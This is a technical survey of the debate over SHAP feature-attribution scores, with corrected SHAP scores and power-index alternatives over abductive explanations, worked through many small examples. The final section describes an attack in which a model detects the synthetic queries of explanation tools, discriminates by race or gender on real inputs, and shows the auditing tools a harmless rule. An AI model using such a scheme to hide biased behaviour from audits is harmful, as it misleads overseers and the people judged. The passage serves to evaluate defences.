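The irrelevant feature's score rises from 1/8 to 1/2, and the score of feature 2, which belongs to the only AXp, falls to 0. With a baseline, any feature whose value in the instance equals its baseline value must score 0, because fixing it changes nothing. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. With the baseline (1, 1, 0), they are 0, −1 and 0, so the irrelevant feature scores 0, as the critics want, but so does feature 1, which is relevant. Using a baseline changes the question again,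 to why the model gives this output rather than its output for the baseline input, and the answer need not agree with relevance any better.

The other two objections are that the examples are artificial and that the two approaches measure unrelated things. Huang and Marques-Silva reply to the first that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory, and that anyone who wants to keep SHAP scores should identify the families of classifiers for which they provably do not mislead. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) adds that such examples may be rare and that they treat classes as numbers. The reply holds only if the examples contradict a claim of the theory. The claim that SHAP scores divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features is not about sufficient sets, so a mismatch with relevance does not contradict it.

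The objection closest to this defence is that feature attribution and feature selection may simply be different measures of importance, so a disagreement between them would not show a fault in either. Huang and Marques-Silva reply with their strongest counterexamples, in which the feature that determines the prediction scores 0 and a feature with no role in it gets the largest score. They write that it would "mystify" them if anyone could interpret such scores without misleading a human decision-maker.

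The gap reading gives the scores a precise meaning. Whether that meaning misleads people depends on what they have been told the scores mean, and here the critics have good evidence. They quote the two promises of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, that a feature without influence scores 0 and that any effect shows up in the scores.

The first of these promises informally restates the null-player axiom. It is true if "influence" means influence on the average output in some situation. If the word means what most people understand by "influence on the prediction", the irrelevant features in the counterexamples refute the promise. Štrumbelj and Kononenko left "influence" undefined, so a defender can save the promise by choosing the first meaning. The second promise is false on either meaning, because feature 1 in the regression model affects the average output in both orders of arrival and determines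 the prediction, yet its contribution is 0.

The defence works for the careful claim that a score is a feature's average share of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. It fails for the claim that early advocates used to recommend the method. Many users of the SHAP tool want to know which inputs drive a prediction, and that wording leaves unclear which claim they are relying on.

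### What other researchers have published

Replies to the counterexamples from named authors are hard to find. Lundberg and Lee's definitions support the gap reading, but they published them in 2017, six years before Huang and Marques-Silva's first report. The independent work relevant to the dispute was done for other purposes, and it gives some support to each side.

*Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) studies how to divide responsibility for the answer to a database query among the facts in the database. Earlier researchers had used the Shapley value for this, with a payoff of 1 if a set of facts is enough to produce the answer and 0 otherwise. Bienvenu and colleagues argue that the uniqueness theorem does not make this the only reasonable measure, because Shapley stated his axioms for games, and what they require of a responsibility measure depends on how one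 turns the query into a game. Under the usual translation, they find only two of the four axioms clearly desirable and another meaningless. They conclude that there is no single valid notion of responsibility.

The argument about translation also applies to classifiers. It undermines the defence of SHAP scores that appeals to the axioms, because satisfying them in the averaging game doesn't show that the averaging game was the right choice. It also makes it harder to claim that the game which agrees with AXps must be the right one. Bienvenu and colleagues do agree with the critics that there are "semantic problems with the SHAP score", and they suggest how to adapt their own measure to repair them, though this takes more computation.

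They also make a remark about units that helps show where the defence is most convincing. When a query returns a number, such as an amount of money, the Shapley value divides it into shares in the same unit. When the answer is true or false, someone has to turn it into 1 or 0 before averaging, and the shares are harder to interpret. A SHAP score for a model that predicts days in hospital is likewise in days above or below the average. For a yes/no classifier, it is a change in the proportion of inputs that get a yes, which is still a definite quantity, but one fewer readers will recognise. For a classifier with several unordered classes, neither the average nor a difference from it has any meaning.

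Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, survey the rules that game theorists use to measure players' influence and that researchers now apply to AI models. They describe how to choose a rule for a given explanation task as an understudied problem. In their account, the Shapley value measures a player's contribution to the outcome of the full set of players. Other rules differ in how much weight they give to sets of different sizes, and these weights reflect an assumption about which sets are likely or relevant. This fits the defender's view that a score answers the question built into its definition, but it doesn't settle which question people ask when they want a prediction explained.

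In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, the slides for an invited talk in July 2026, Marques-Silva (2026) still declares the core premises of SHAP and similar methods disproved and calls rigorous explainability with LIME, SHAP or Anchors a "myth". He groups SHAP with LIME and Anchors, two other popular explanation tools, but Anchors produces if-then rules, so a rule that doesn't hold is a failure by the tool's own standard. A SHAP score is not a rule, so any criticism of it has to be based on what people use it for.

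## The repair that keeps the Shapley value and changes the game

The critics' own remedy is to keep the Shapley value but change the game it is applied to. This follows from a change in their view in May 2024, when Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argued in *On Correcting SHAP Scores* that the fault lies in the characteristic function alone.

Their argument rests on Shapley's uniqueness theorem, which implies that anyone who accepts the axioms but rejects the scores must reject the game. The theorem doesn't oblige anyone to accept the axioms, and other researchers had already replaced the Shapley value with other power indices, which are rules from the study of voting that measure each voter's influence. Létoffé and colleagues object that the resulting scores don't satisfy Shapley's axioms. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, still attributes the flaws to the game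 and not to Shapley values themselves.

### What the critics require of a game

Létoffé and colleagues find three faults in using the average output as a payoff. The average depends on the numbers assigned to the classes, does not reflect whether a set of features is sufficient, and makes no sense for classes with no natural order. Because of the first fault, changing the class numbers raised an irrelevant feature's score from 1/2 to 50, while the decisive feature still scored 0.

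*Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the 2025 version of the paper, lists the properties that a characteristic function should have instead:

- Weak value independence: replacing the model's output values with other values, one for one, changes no score.
- Strong value independence: the scores also stay the same if the replacement merges some outputs, as long as no other output becomes equal to the one being explained.
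- Compliance with relevance: a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.
- Numerical neutrality: the function also works when the classes are not numbers.

In the classifier with classes 0, 3 and 4, where the prediction was 3, weak value independence covers swapping 0 and 4, and strong value independence also covers merging them into a single class, "not 3".

The list of properties is a response to the known counterexamples, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* acknowledges that other problems might call for more. Huang and Marques-Silva had judged scores by compliance with relevance all along. They define a "misleading" score as one that violates this criterion, so their claim that the new scores do not mislead is true by definition and persuades only readers who already accept the criterion.

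### The candidates

All the proposed games start by testing whether an input x gets the same prediction as the instance. This test doesn't use the numbers assigned to the classes, so all of them satisfy value independence and numerical neutrality. The games differ in how they use the results.

| Payoff of a set S | Value independence | Compliance with relevance | Numerical neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
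| Average output (the SHAP game) | no | no | no |
| Share of the inputs agreeing with v on S that get the prediction c | yes | no | yes |
| 1 if S is sufficient, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 if S is not sufficient, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 if changing only features in S can change the prediction, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | yes |

The game in the second row is the closest to the SHAP game, and it corrects the scores for the classifier with three classes. That classifier outputs 3 at (1, 1) and on half of all inputs. Fixing x1 raises this share to 1 and fixing x2 leaves it at 1/2, so feature 1 scores 1/2 and feature 2 scores 0. A decisive feature always has a positive score in this game, because fixing it raises the share to 1 whatever else is fixed. A version of the SHAP tool built on this game misordered no features on six small decision trees where the original tool misordered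 some.

For yes/no classifiers, however, the second row changes at most the signs of the scores. The share of inputs that get the prediction is the average output if the prediction is 1, and 1 minus the average if it is 0, so the scores stay the same in the first case and reverse sign in the second. At (0, 0, 0, 1) in the four-feature function, the irrelevant feature 1 still has the largest score.

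*Towards trustable SHAP scores* also rejects baselines, because a baseline game only uses inputs that combine values from the instance and the baseline. If a feature has a third possible value, or the same value in both, some inputs never enter the calculation. Changing the model's output on those inputs can change the AXps but cannot change the scores. This shows that baseline scores cannot comply with relevance in general. The paper's conclusion that they are not "well-defined" in such cases is an overstatement, because they can still be computed.

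### The sufficiency game

The third row of the table is the *sufficiency game*, and a feature's Shapley value in this game is its *corrected SHAP score*. The proof that this score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant takes only a few steps.

Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so each added feature changes the payoff by 0 or 1. A feature's Shapley value is a sum of these changes with positive weights, so it is zero only if the feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

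- An irrelevant feature never does that, for the reason given with the definition of relevance, so its score is 0.
- Suppose feature i is relevant, and let X be an AXp that contains it. By the definition of an AXp, X without i is not sufficient. Adding i to the rest of X raises the payoff from 0 to 1, so the score is positive.

In the sufficiency game, a feature earns credit only when its arrival settles the prediction, and the credit is the same whether that arrival raises or lowers the average. In the three-class classifier, feature 1 therefore earns 1 in both orders, and its contributions no longer cancel.

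In every order of arrival, exactly one feature completes a sufficient set, so a feature's corrected score is the probability that it is that feature in a random order. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power in the same way, by how often the voter's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Marques-Silva and colleagues cite this measure as their model and point out that the averaging game has no such precedent in the study of voting.

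The last two rows of the table add no new scores. Assigning 1 to insufficient sets only reverses every sign. Assigning 1 to sets that can change the prediction gives exactly the same scores as the sufficiency game. The features in S can change the prediction exactly when the features outside S are not sufficient. So if adding feature i to S makes the set sufficient, the features outside S can change the prediction with i but not without it. These two contributions of i have equal weights in the Shapley formula because reversing the order in which features are added turns one into the other. A corrected score therefore measures both a feature's part in guaranteeing the prediction and its part in changing it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* presents the general form of this result as new, but it is an instance of a standard fact in game theory, that a game and its "dual" have the same Shapley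 values.

### The counterexamples recomputed

In the switch at (1, 0, 1), the only AXp is {1, 2}. Whichever of these two features arrives second settles the prediction, so each scores 1/2 and feature 3 scores 0.

At (1, 1, 1) the AXps are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so a sufficient set needs feature 2 and at least one of the others. In four of the six orders, feature 2 comes after another feature and completes a sufficient set. In the other two, feature 2 comes first and the next feature completes the set, feature 1 in one order and feature 3 in the other. The scores of features 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

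| Instance | AXps | SHAP scores | Corrected SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at (1, 0, 1) | {1, 2} | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Switch at (1, 1, 1) | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Four features at (0, 0, 0, 1) | {2, 3, 4} | −11/64, then 23/192 three times | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Classes 0, 3 and 4 at (1, 1) | {1} | 0, 1/2 | 1, 0 |

The second row may still surprise a reader because feature 3 gets 1/6, as much as the switch. At (1, 1, 1), as at (1, 0, 1), the switch selects x2, and x3 plays no part in computing the output. Feature 3 gets this score because x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 would together guarantee the output if the position of the switch were unknown. The corrected scores give features credit for explanations that could have held, even ones that don't describe how the model reached its answer.

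The meningitis patient is an example with more AXps, namely {2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 5, 6, 7}. Feature 5, which is relevant but had a SHAP score of 0, now gets 1/140. Its score is small because it settles the prediction only if it completes the group {1, 5, 6, 7} before features 2, 3 and 4 are added. Feature 2 scores about 0.57 and feature 1 about 0.26, although their SHAP scores were almost equal. Features 3 and 4 score about 0.07 each.

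### Regression and the choice of a tolerance

A regression model predicts a number, and requiring exactly the same number for every input would often be too strict. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* therefore counts two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a tolerance δ, which may be 0. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features keeps the output within δ of the prediction. The rest of the construction is unchanged.

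The tolerance can determine which features are relevant. An example is the earlier regression model, again at (1, 1), which outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1 and either 3/2 or −1/2 otherwise.

| Tolerance δ | AXps | Corrected scores of features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | {1} | 1, 0 |
| from 1/2 to just below 3/2 | {1} and {2} | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3/2 or more | the empty set | 0, 0 |

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* sets δ to 0.5 for this model and reports {1} as the only AXp. Under the paper's definition, a difference of exactly 0.5 counts as no change, so {2} is also an AXp. The reported result requires a slightly smaller δ. Létoffé and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 overview by requiring equal outputs for this example.

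Requiring exactly equal outputs can also give misleading scores when outputs vary smoothly. Suppose a model outputs 100·x1 + 0.001·x2, with both features between 0 and 1, and the instance is (1, 1). With a tolerance of δ = 0, the output is certain only if both features are fixed, so each scores 1/2, although x1 matters 100,000 times as much as x2. With δ = 1, the scores are 1 and 0. The SHAP scores, which require no tolerance, are 50 and 0.0005.

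Marques-Silva and colleagues add a second tolerance, for the features, so that a real-valued feature counts as fixed if it stays close to its value in the instance. This suits noisy measurements. But if the prediction changes anywhere in that small neighbourhood, even fixing every feature does not guarantee the prediction, so no set is sufficient and every feature scores 0.

### What the repair gives up

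If a model predicts 12 days in hospital and its average prediction is 5, the SHAP scores are in days and add up to 7. The corrected scores add up to 1 whatever the prediction, unless the empty set is sufficient or no set is, so they can't be used to divide the 7-day difference among the features.

This loss follows from value independence. Suppose a rule's scores always add up to the gap, and we replace class 4 with 40 in the classifier with classes 0, 3 and 4. The average output rises from 5/2 to 23/2, so the gap at (1, 1) goes from 1/2 to −17/2. At least one score must then change, which violates value independence, so no choice of game can satisfy both requirements. For unordered classes the gap has no meaning, and nothing is lost by giving it up, but for a model that predicts days or money, the gap is what many users want explained.

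Corrected scores are also never negative, since adding a feature can't lower the payoff, so they don't show the direction of a feature's effect. In the switch, the SHAP score of −3/8 for x2 = 0 shows that this value lowered the output, and the corrected score of 1/2 doesn't. The critics have a partial answer, because *Towards trustable SHAP scores* takes positive and negative SHAP scores alike to mean that the feature "can contribute to changing the prediction". On that reading, the sign never carried any information. But a positive SHAP score does mean that a value raised the average output, on balance, and a patient might want to know which of their values raised the predicted risk.

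The third loss is information about how often an insufficient set of features yields the prediction. Imagine a lender whose model approves anyone with an adequate income, except people who live in one of 1,000 districts. Half of all possible applicants have an adequate income. For an approved applicant, income and district together form the only AXp, so each has a corrected score of 1/2. But fixing income alone secures approval in 99.9 per cent of cases, while fixing district alone secures it in half. The SHAP scores, about 0.49975 for income and 0.00075 for district, reflect this difference, but the sufficiency game assigns 0 to each feature on its own because neither guarantees approval.

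The critics' general reply to such concerns is that corrected scores are still Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* stresses that they keep Shapley's axioms as well as gaining the new properties. For the null-player axiom this is a real improvement, because the null players of the sufficiency game are exactly the irrelevant features. Additivity is less useful for the corrected scores. The SHAP score of a feature in an average of 100 decision trees is the average of its scores in the separate trees, because the average output of the combined model is the average of the trees' average outputs. Sufficiency games don't combine this way, because adding two of them produces payoffs of 2, which no sufficiency game has. The axiom still holds, but it gives a user no information about combining models. Bienvenu and colleagues had made a similar complaint about databases.

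Marques-Silva and colleagues justify ignoring near-sufficient sets by analogy with voting. They want to credit the features that are critical to a decision, in the same way that a voter is critical if a coalition wins with them and loses without them. A coalition just short of a majority still loses. The analogy is weaker for a classifier, because a near-sufficient set of features can still be enough to predict the decision almost perfectly, as an applicant's income can be for a loan.

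One could try to recover the lost information by counting a set as sufficient when it yields the prediction often enough, say in 80 per cent of cases. Researchers have studied such probabilistic abductive explanations, and Marques-Silva points out that a set that passes the threshold can fail it after gaining a feature. The proof above then no longer holds, and an irrelevant feature can again get the largest score in absolute value. In the four-feature function at (0, 0, 0, 1), 13 of the 16 inputs get the output 1, so the empty set passes an 80 per cent threshold. Fixing x1 alone lowers the share to 5/8, below the threshold. The only other sets that pass are those containing features 2, 3 and 4. In the resulting game, feature 1, which is irrelevant, scores −1/4 and each of the others scores 1/12.

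## The replacement by power indices over abductive explanations

Computing the corrected SHAP score still requires considering every set of features. Other proposals start from the list of an instance's AXps and score each feature by the AXps that contain it. Irrelevant features score zero because no AXp contains them.

Counting AXps predates the counterexamples. In 2020, Marques-Silva and several co-authors used the number of AXps containing a feature as a rule of thumb, which they called the "hit rate". In the February 2023 paper that rejected SHAP scores, Huang and Marques-Silva also proposed a replacement, a count of AXps that gives more weight to smaller ones.

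In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) came to the idea from a practical problem with AXps. Suppose a lender approves anyone over 20 who wants the loan for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all three conditions has three AXps: age and purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. If the lender reports only the first, the applicant can't tell whether the credit score mattered. Listing all the AXps would show this, but the list can be too long to read, so Biradar and colleagues condense it into one number per feature.

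### Three ways to count AXps

Take the classifier x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND x4) at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. Feature 1 guarantees the output alone, and features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee it together, so the AXps are {1} and {2, 3, 4}. All four features are relevant. Biradar and colleagues propose three scores:

- Holler-Packel index: the number of AXps that contain the feature.
- Deegan-Packel index: the sum of 1/|S| over all AXps S that contain the feature.
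- Responsibility index: 1/|S| for the smallest AXp S that contains the feature, or 0 if there is none.

The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices come from the study of voting, where the counterpart of an AXp is a winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. In the example, each feature occurs in one AXp, so the Holler-Packel index is 1 for all of them. The Deegan-Packel index divides one point equally among the members of each AXp, which gives feature 1 a whole point and the others 1/3 each. The responsibility index adapts a measure of causal strength by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. It also gives 1 and 1/3, but it depends only on the size of the smallest AXp containing the feature, not on how many AXps contain it.

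Different papers scale these scores differently. Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey independently proposed "formal feature attribution" in 2023, which is the share of AXps that contain the feature, or 1/2 for all four features here. As Biradar and colleagues point out, this is the Holler-Packel index, and the weighted version that Yu and his co-authors also propose is the Deegan-Packel index. Scaled to sum to 1, the Holler-Packel scores are 1/4 each, and the Deegan-Packel scores are 1/2 and 1/6. Scaling never changes the order of the features within an instance, but it matters when comparing two instances.

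### What the uniqueness theorems settle

Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one with a certain list of properties. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices have three properties in common:

- Null feature: a feature that occurs in no AXp scores 0.
- Symmetry: renumbering the features doesn't change their scores.
- Minimal monotonicity: if the AXps that contain a feature in one instance also contain it in a second instance, its score in the second is at least as high. If the feature has exactly the same AXps in both, its scores are equal.

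A fourth property fixes the sum of the scores. For the Holler-Packel index, the sum must equal the total size of all the AXps, which is 4 in the example. For the Deegan-Packel index, it must equal the number of AXps, which is 2.

The proof is by induction on the number of AXps an instance has. With a single AXp, symmetry and the required sum determine the scores of its members, and every other feature gets 0. With several AXps, if a feature is missing from at least one of them, deleting every AXp that doesn't contain it gives a shorter list. That list belongs to some other instance, whose scores are already determined, and by monotonicity the feature has the same score in both. The remaining features occur in every AXp, so they have equal scores by symmetry, and the required sum determines those scores.

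The same proof works for many other sums. Suppose each AXp S contributes a total of g to the scores, where g depends only on |S|. A feature's score must then be the sum of g/|S| over the AXps that contain it. The Holler-Packel index is the case g = |S|, the Deegan-Packel index is the case g = 1, and g = 1/|S| would favour small AXps even more. Choosing the sum therefore amounts to choosing the index, and the theorems give no reason to prefer one sum over another. Biradar and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and say that they favour none of their three indices.

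The responsibility index needs different properties. A feature must score at least as high as any feature whose smallest AXp is larger than its own, and a feature whose only AXp is itself must score 1. The last property, contraction, says that when several relevant features are merged into one, the merged feature may not score more than the sum of their scores. It must score exactly that sum if the merged features form an AXp that is the smallest for each of them. In the example, merging features 2, 3 and 4 produces a feature that guarantees the output on its own, so it scores 1, the sum of the three separate scores of 1/3.

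Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score that always sums to 1 across features can satisfy null feature, symmetry and minimal monotonicity. Suppose there are four features and the only AXp is {1, 2}. Features 1 and 2 then score 1/2 each. In a second instance with the AXps {1, 2} and {3, 4}, monotonicity keeps features 1 and 2 at 1/2, and the same argument gives 1/2 to features 3 and 4, so the scores sum to 2.

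This result explains how the indices differ from the corrected SHAP score better than the reason Biradar and colleagues give. They rule out the Shapley value because its formula uses sets that are not AXps. But a set is sufficient exactly when it contains an AXp, so the AXps determine every payoff in the sufficiency game and therefore the corrected SHAP scores. The corrected scores differ from the indices because they violate minimal monotonicity. They always sum to 1 when the prediction is not constant, so a new AXp without feature 1 can lower feature 1's score.

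One of the paper's examples shows why someone might want either behaviour. A lender rejects a 22-year-old who wants to buy property and has a credit score of 0 and 50,000 in the bank. Under one set of rules, the AXps are {age, credit}, {age, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}. Under another, only the first two remain. Age occurs in the same two AXps, so its Holler-Packel index stays at 2 and its Deegan-Packel index at 1, but its corrected SHAP score rises from 5/12 to 2/3.

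Under the second set of rules, this applicant would get the loan at the age of 19. Under the first set, changing only the age would not help, because the other three features guarantee rejection on their own. The corrected score reflects this difference, but the two counts don't. On the other hand, Biradar and colleagues suggest that developers could use the indices to compare models, and a developer could correctly conclude from them that the reasons involving age have not changed.

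### Critical features

*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) places these indices in a larger family. As with voters, a feature is *critical* for a sufficient set if the set is no longer sufficient without it. Every feature in an AXp is critical for it, but a larger sufficient set may have only one critical feature, or none. In the example, feature 1 is the only critical feature of {1, 2, 3}, and the full set has no critical feature because it contains both AXps.

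They build a score in two steps. They first choose a formula from the study of voting, which they call a template, and then choose the characteristic function that the formula uses. The Shapley-Shubik template gives ordinary SHAP scores in the SHAP game and corrected SHAP scores in the sufficiency game. There are seven templates in all, including the three that Biradar and colleagues had used. Two of the others are easy to state for the sufficiency game:

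- Banzhaf index: the proportion of sets without the feature that become sufficient when the feature joins. The lawyer John Banzhaf popularised it in 1965 in a critique of weighted voting.
- Johnston index: each sufficient set that has critical features divides one point equally among them, and a feature's score is the sum of its shares.

Létoffé and colleagues also propose a new score, *coverage*, which has no counterpart in voting. It is the proportion of all inputs that agree with the instance on at least one AXp containing the feature, so it measures how widely the feature's explanations apply.

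In the example, feature 1 and each other feature have the following scores. The last column is the first score divided by the second, which removes differences in scale.

| Score | Feature 1 | Features 2, 3 and 4, each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel, scaled to sum to 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel, scaled to sum to 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Coverage | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 |
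| SHAP score | 17/64 | 11/192 | about 4.6 |
| Banzhaf | 7/8 | 1/8 | 7 |
| Corrected SHAP score (Shapley-Shubik) | 3/4 | 1/12 | 9 |
| Johnston | 7 | 1/3 | 21 |

For the Banzhaf scores, adding feature 1 makes seven of the eight sets without it sufficient. The eighth, {2, 3, 4}, is already sufficient. Adding feature 2 makes only one of the eight sets without it sufficient, namely {3, 4}. For the corrected SHAP score, feature 1 settles the prediction unless it arrives last, which happens in a quarter of the orders. The other three features share that quarter.

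Feature 1 also has the highest SHAP score, so this instance is not a counterexample. The SHAP scores are closer together than the corrected scores because SHAP credits features 2, 3 and 4 for raising the average output even when they don't determine the prediction. For example, fixing x2 alone raises the average from 9/16 to 5/8.

The other rows differ because the scores value sets differently. The Holler-Packel index treats {1} and {2, 3, 4} as equally good explanations and gives every member full credit. The Deegan-Packel index also treats them as equal but splits the credit among the members. The Banzhaf, Johnston and Shapley-Shubik formulas use all sufficient sets, including the six that contain feature 1 and only some of the others. Feature 1 is critical in all six, so its lead over the other features grows.

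The grouping of features also matters. The August 2026 guide by Naudot and colleagues includes the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It applies Shapley's rule first between the groups and then within each group. If features 2, 3 and 4 form one group and feature 1 is alone, the Owen values in the sufficiency game are 1/2 for feature 1 and 1/6 for each of the others, the same as the scaled Deegan-Packel scores. In this instance, the Deegan-Packel index scores features 2, 3 and 4 as if they always acted together.

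The guide also defines a much simpler score for each feature, the payoff of the full set minus the payoff of the set without that feature. In the sufficiency game, this score is 1 for features that occur in every AXp and 0 for all others. All four features in the example score 0, because removing any one of them leaves one AXp intact. A well-known rule from game theory, applied to the sufficiency game, can therefore give 0 to every relevant feature.

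### Which properties separate the indices

The demand that started the dispute, that a feature score zero exactly when it is irrelevant, can't decide between the indices. All seven templates meet it with the payoffs that Létoffé and colleagues assign to them for AXps and sufficient sets. All of these scores are also unaffected when someone renumbers the classes. Those are the only two properties that Létoffé and colleagues call mandatory, so the choice has to rest on something else. Four other properties do separate the main candidates:

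| Score | Same from AXps and CXps | Always sums to 1 | Ignores AXps without the feature | Respects replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel count | no | no | yes | no |
| Deegan-Packel, unscaled | no | no | yes | no |
| Responsibility | no | no | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf | yes | no | no | yes |
| Corrected SHAP score | yes | yes | no | yes |

The first column concerns the duality between AXps and CXps. Each list determines the other, but a score can still depend on which list it uses. In the example, the CXps are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Over AXps, the Holler-Packel index is the same for all four features, but over CXps it is 3 for feature 1 and 1 for each of the others. Over AXps, the responsibility index favours feature 1, but over CXps it is 1/2 for every feature.

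The order of two features can even reverse if one counts their occurrences in CXps instead of AXps. Létoffé and colleagues consider x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)) at (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the AXps {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} and the CXps {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Feature 1 occurs in two AXps and feature 2 in one, but feature 1 occurs in one CXp and feature 2 in two. The Deegan-Packel index ranks feature 1 higher over AXps and ties the two features over CXps. The corrected SHAP scores are 7/12 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2 with both lists, and the Banzhaf index also stays the same.

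A defender of the counts could reply that the two lists can give different rankings without contradiction, because fixing the features in an AXp guarantees the prediction, while changing those in a CXp can alter it. Anyone who publishes such a score would then have to say which list it uses. The name may not be enough, because the responsibility index of Biradar and colleagues uses AXps, while the measure by Chockler and Halpern that inspired it corresponds to the version over CXps.

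In the last column of the table, feature i can *replace* feature j if every sufficient set that contains j but not i stays sufficient when j is swapped for i. Feature i is then at least as useful as j in every situation, so it would be odd for j to score higher. Game theorists have long used this comparison for voters.

Létoffé and colleagues give an example in which the Holler-Packel index scores a feature below one it can replace, though they don't describe it in terms of replacement. The AXps are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Feature 1 can replace any other feature because it is sufficient alone, but it occurs in only one AXp and feature 2 occurs in two, so feature 2 gets twice the score.

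They report that simple examples against the Deegan-Packel index are harder to find, but a weighted vote supplies one. Take a classifier with five yes/no features that outputs 1 when

35·x1 + 20·x2 + 15·x3 + 15·x4 + 15·x5 ≥ 51,

and explain the output at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). A set of features is sufficient when its weights add up to at least 51. Feature 2 can replace feature 3, since 20 is more than 15. The AXps are {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}.

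| Score | Feature 2 (weight 20) | Feature 3 (weight 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel count | 2 | 3 |
| Deegan-Packel, unscaled | 3/4 | 11/12 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 5/16 | 3/16 |
| Corrected SHAP score | 1/5 | 7/60 |

Both counts rank feature 3 higher even though its weight is smaller, because a feature with a small weight must be combined with more features to form an explanation, and there are more ways to choose them. This is a serious objection to the counts as measures of importance. The classifier is an ordinary linear one, and few people would accept a ranking that reverses the order of its weights when every feature has the same value.

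The responsibility index avoids this problem. Suppose feature i can replace feature j, and take the smallest AXp that contains j. If it also contains i, i scores at least as high as j. If not, replacing j with i gives a sufficient set of the same size, and some AXp inside it must contain i, because the original AXp without j was not sufficient. Feature i therefore occurs in an AXp that is no larger, so it scores at least as high as j.

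But the responsibility index also has a weakness, because it ignores how many AXps contain a feature. Létoffé and colleagues give the example of the AXp {1, 8} and ten AXps of three features, each containing feature 2 and two of the features 3 to 7. (Their list prints {2, 5, 6} twice, and the second should evidently be {2, 6, 7}.) Feature 1 scores 1/2 and feature 2 scores 1/3, although feature 2 occurs in ten of the eleven AXps. They consider feature 2 clearly more important. Neither feature can replace the other in an AXp, so this judgement rests on intuition, but the other scores support it. The Banzhaf index is 39/64 for feature 2 and 19/64 for feature 1, and the corrected SHAP scores are 5/14 and 4/21.

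Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf scores are the most interesting because they have the most properties. In their comparison, the two differ only in whether the scores sum to the payoff of the full set. The Banzhaf scores sum to 5/4 in the OR example and to less than 1 in other instances. A fixed sum is essential for dividing money among partners, but it is hard to see what a fixed sum of 1 contributes when one wants to know which features a prediction depends on, since it no longer represents the gap between the prediction and the average. The Banzhaf index is easier to interpret for that purpose. It is the probability that fixing the feature settles an otherwise open prediction, when a separate coin toss decides whether each of the other features is fixed or left free.

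The two papers seem to contradict each other in two places because they define symmetry and minimal monotonicity differently. Létoffé and colleagues list symmetry as a property that the Deegan-Packel, Holler-Packel and responsibility templates lack, while Biradar and colleagues prove that their indices have it. Létoffé and colleagues test the templates with arbitrary characteristic functions, including one that treats two features alike although only one of them occurs in an AXp. Biradar and colleagues only require that renumbering features make no difference. For minimal monotonicity, Létoffé and colleagues compare two features within one instance, and the corrected SHAP score satisfies this condition. Biradar and colleagues use a stricter condition that compares instances, and the corrected score violates it, as the rejected loan applicant shows.

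### Attacks that hide a biased rule

Biradar and colleagues also tested their indices on models built to make explanation tools produce misleading explanations. Dylan Slack and colleagues devised this attack in 2020 against the SHAP tool and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for inputs near the instance. Both tools query the model on artificial inputs. LIME adds random noise to the instance, and the SHAP tool replaces some of its features with values from background data. Many of these inputs look unlike any real person.

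The attack exploits this with a two-stage model. The first stage predicts whether an input is realistic. If it is, the model decides based only on a sensitive feature, such as race. If it isn't, the model uses harmless features unrelated to the sensitive one. The model thus discriminates against real people, but the outputs it gives the tools come mostly from its harmless rule.

Biradar and colleagues built such models for two datasets. COMPAS has 6,172 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, with race as the sensitive feature. Its harmless rule predicted whether exactly one of two made-up features was 1. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, with gender as the sensitive feature, and its harmless rule used the loan rate as a percentage of income. For every test instance, they listed all the AXps, computed the three indices and checked which features came first, allowing ties.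 They then checked which features came first with LIME or the SHAP tool.

A good method should usually rank the sensitive feature first, because the model treats most test instances as realistic. The percentages below are how often each method did so in the run featured in the paper and on average over ten runs with different random seeds. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices gave the same percentages.

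| Dataset and attack | Attacked tool: one run | Ten runs | Responsibility: one run | Ten runs | Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel: one run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME attack | 0 | 0 | 92.1 | 91 | 84.5 | 83 |
| COMPAS, SHAP attack | 41.6 | 24 | 94.6 | 93 | 86.7 | 84 |
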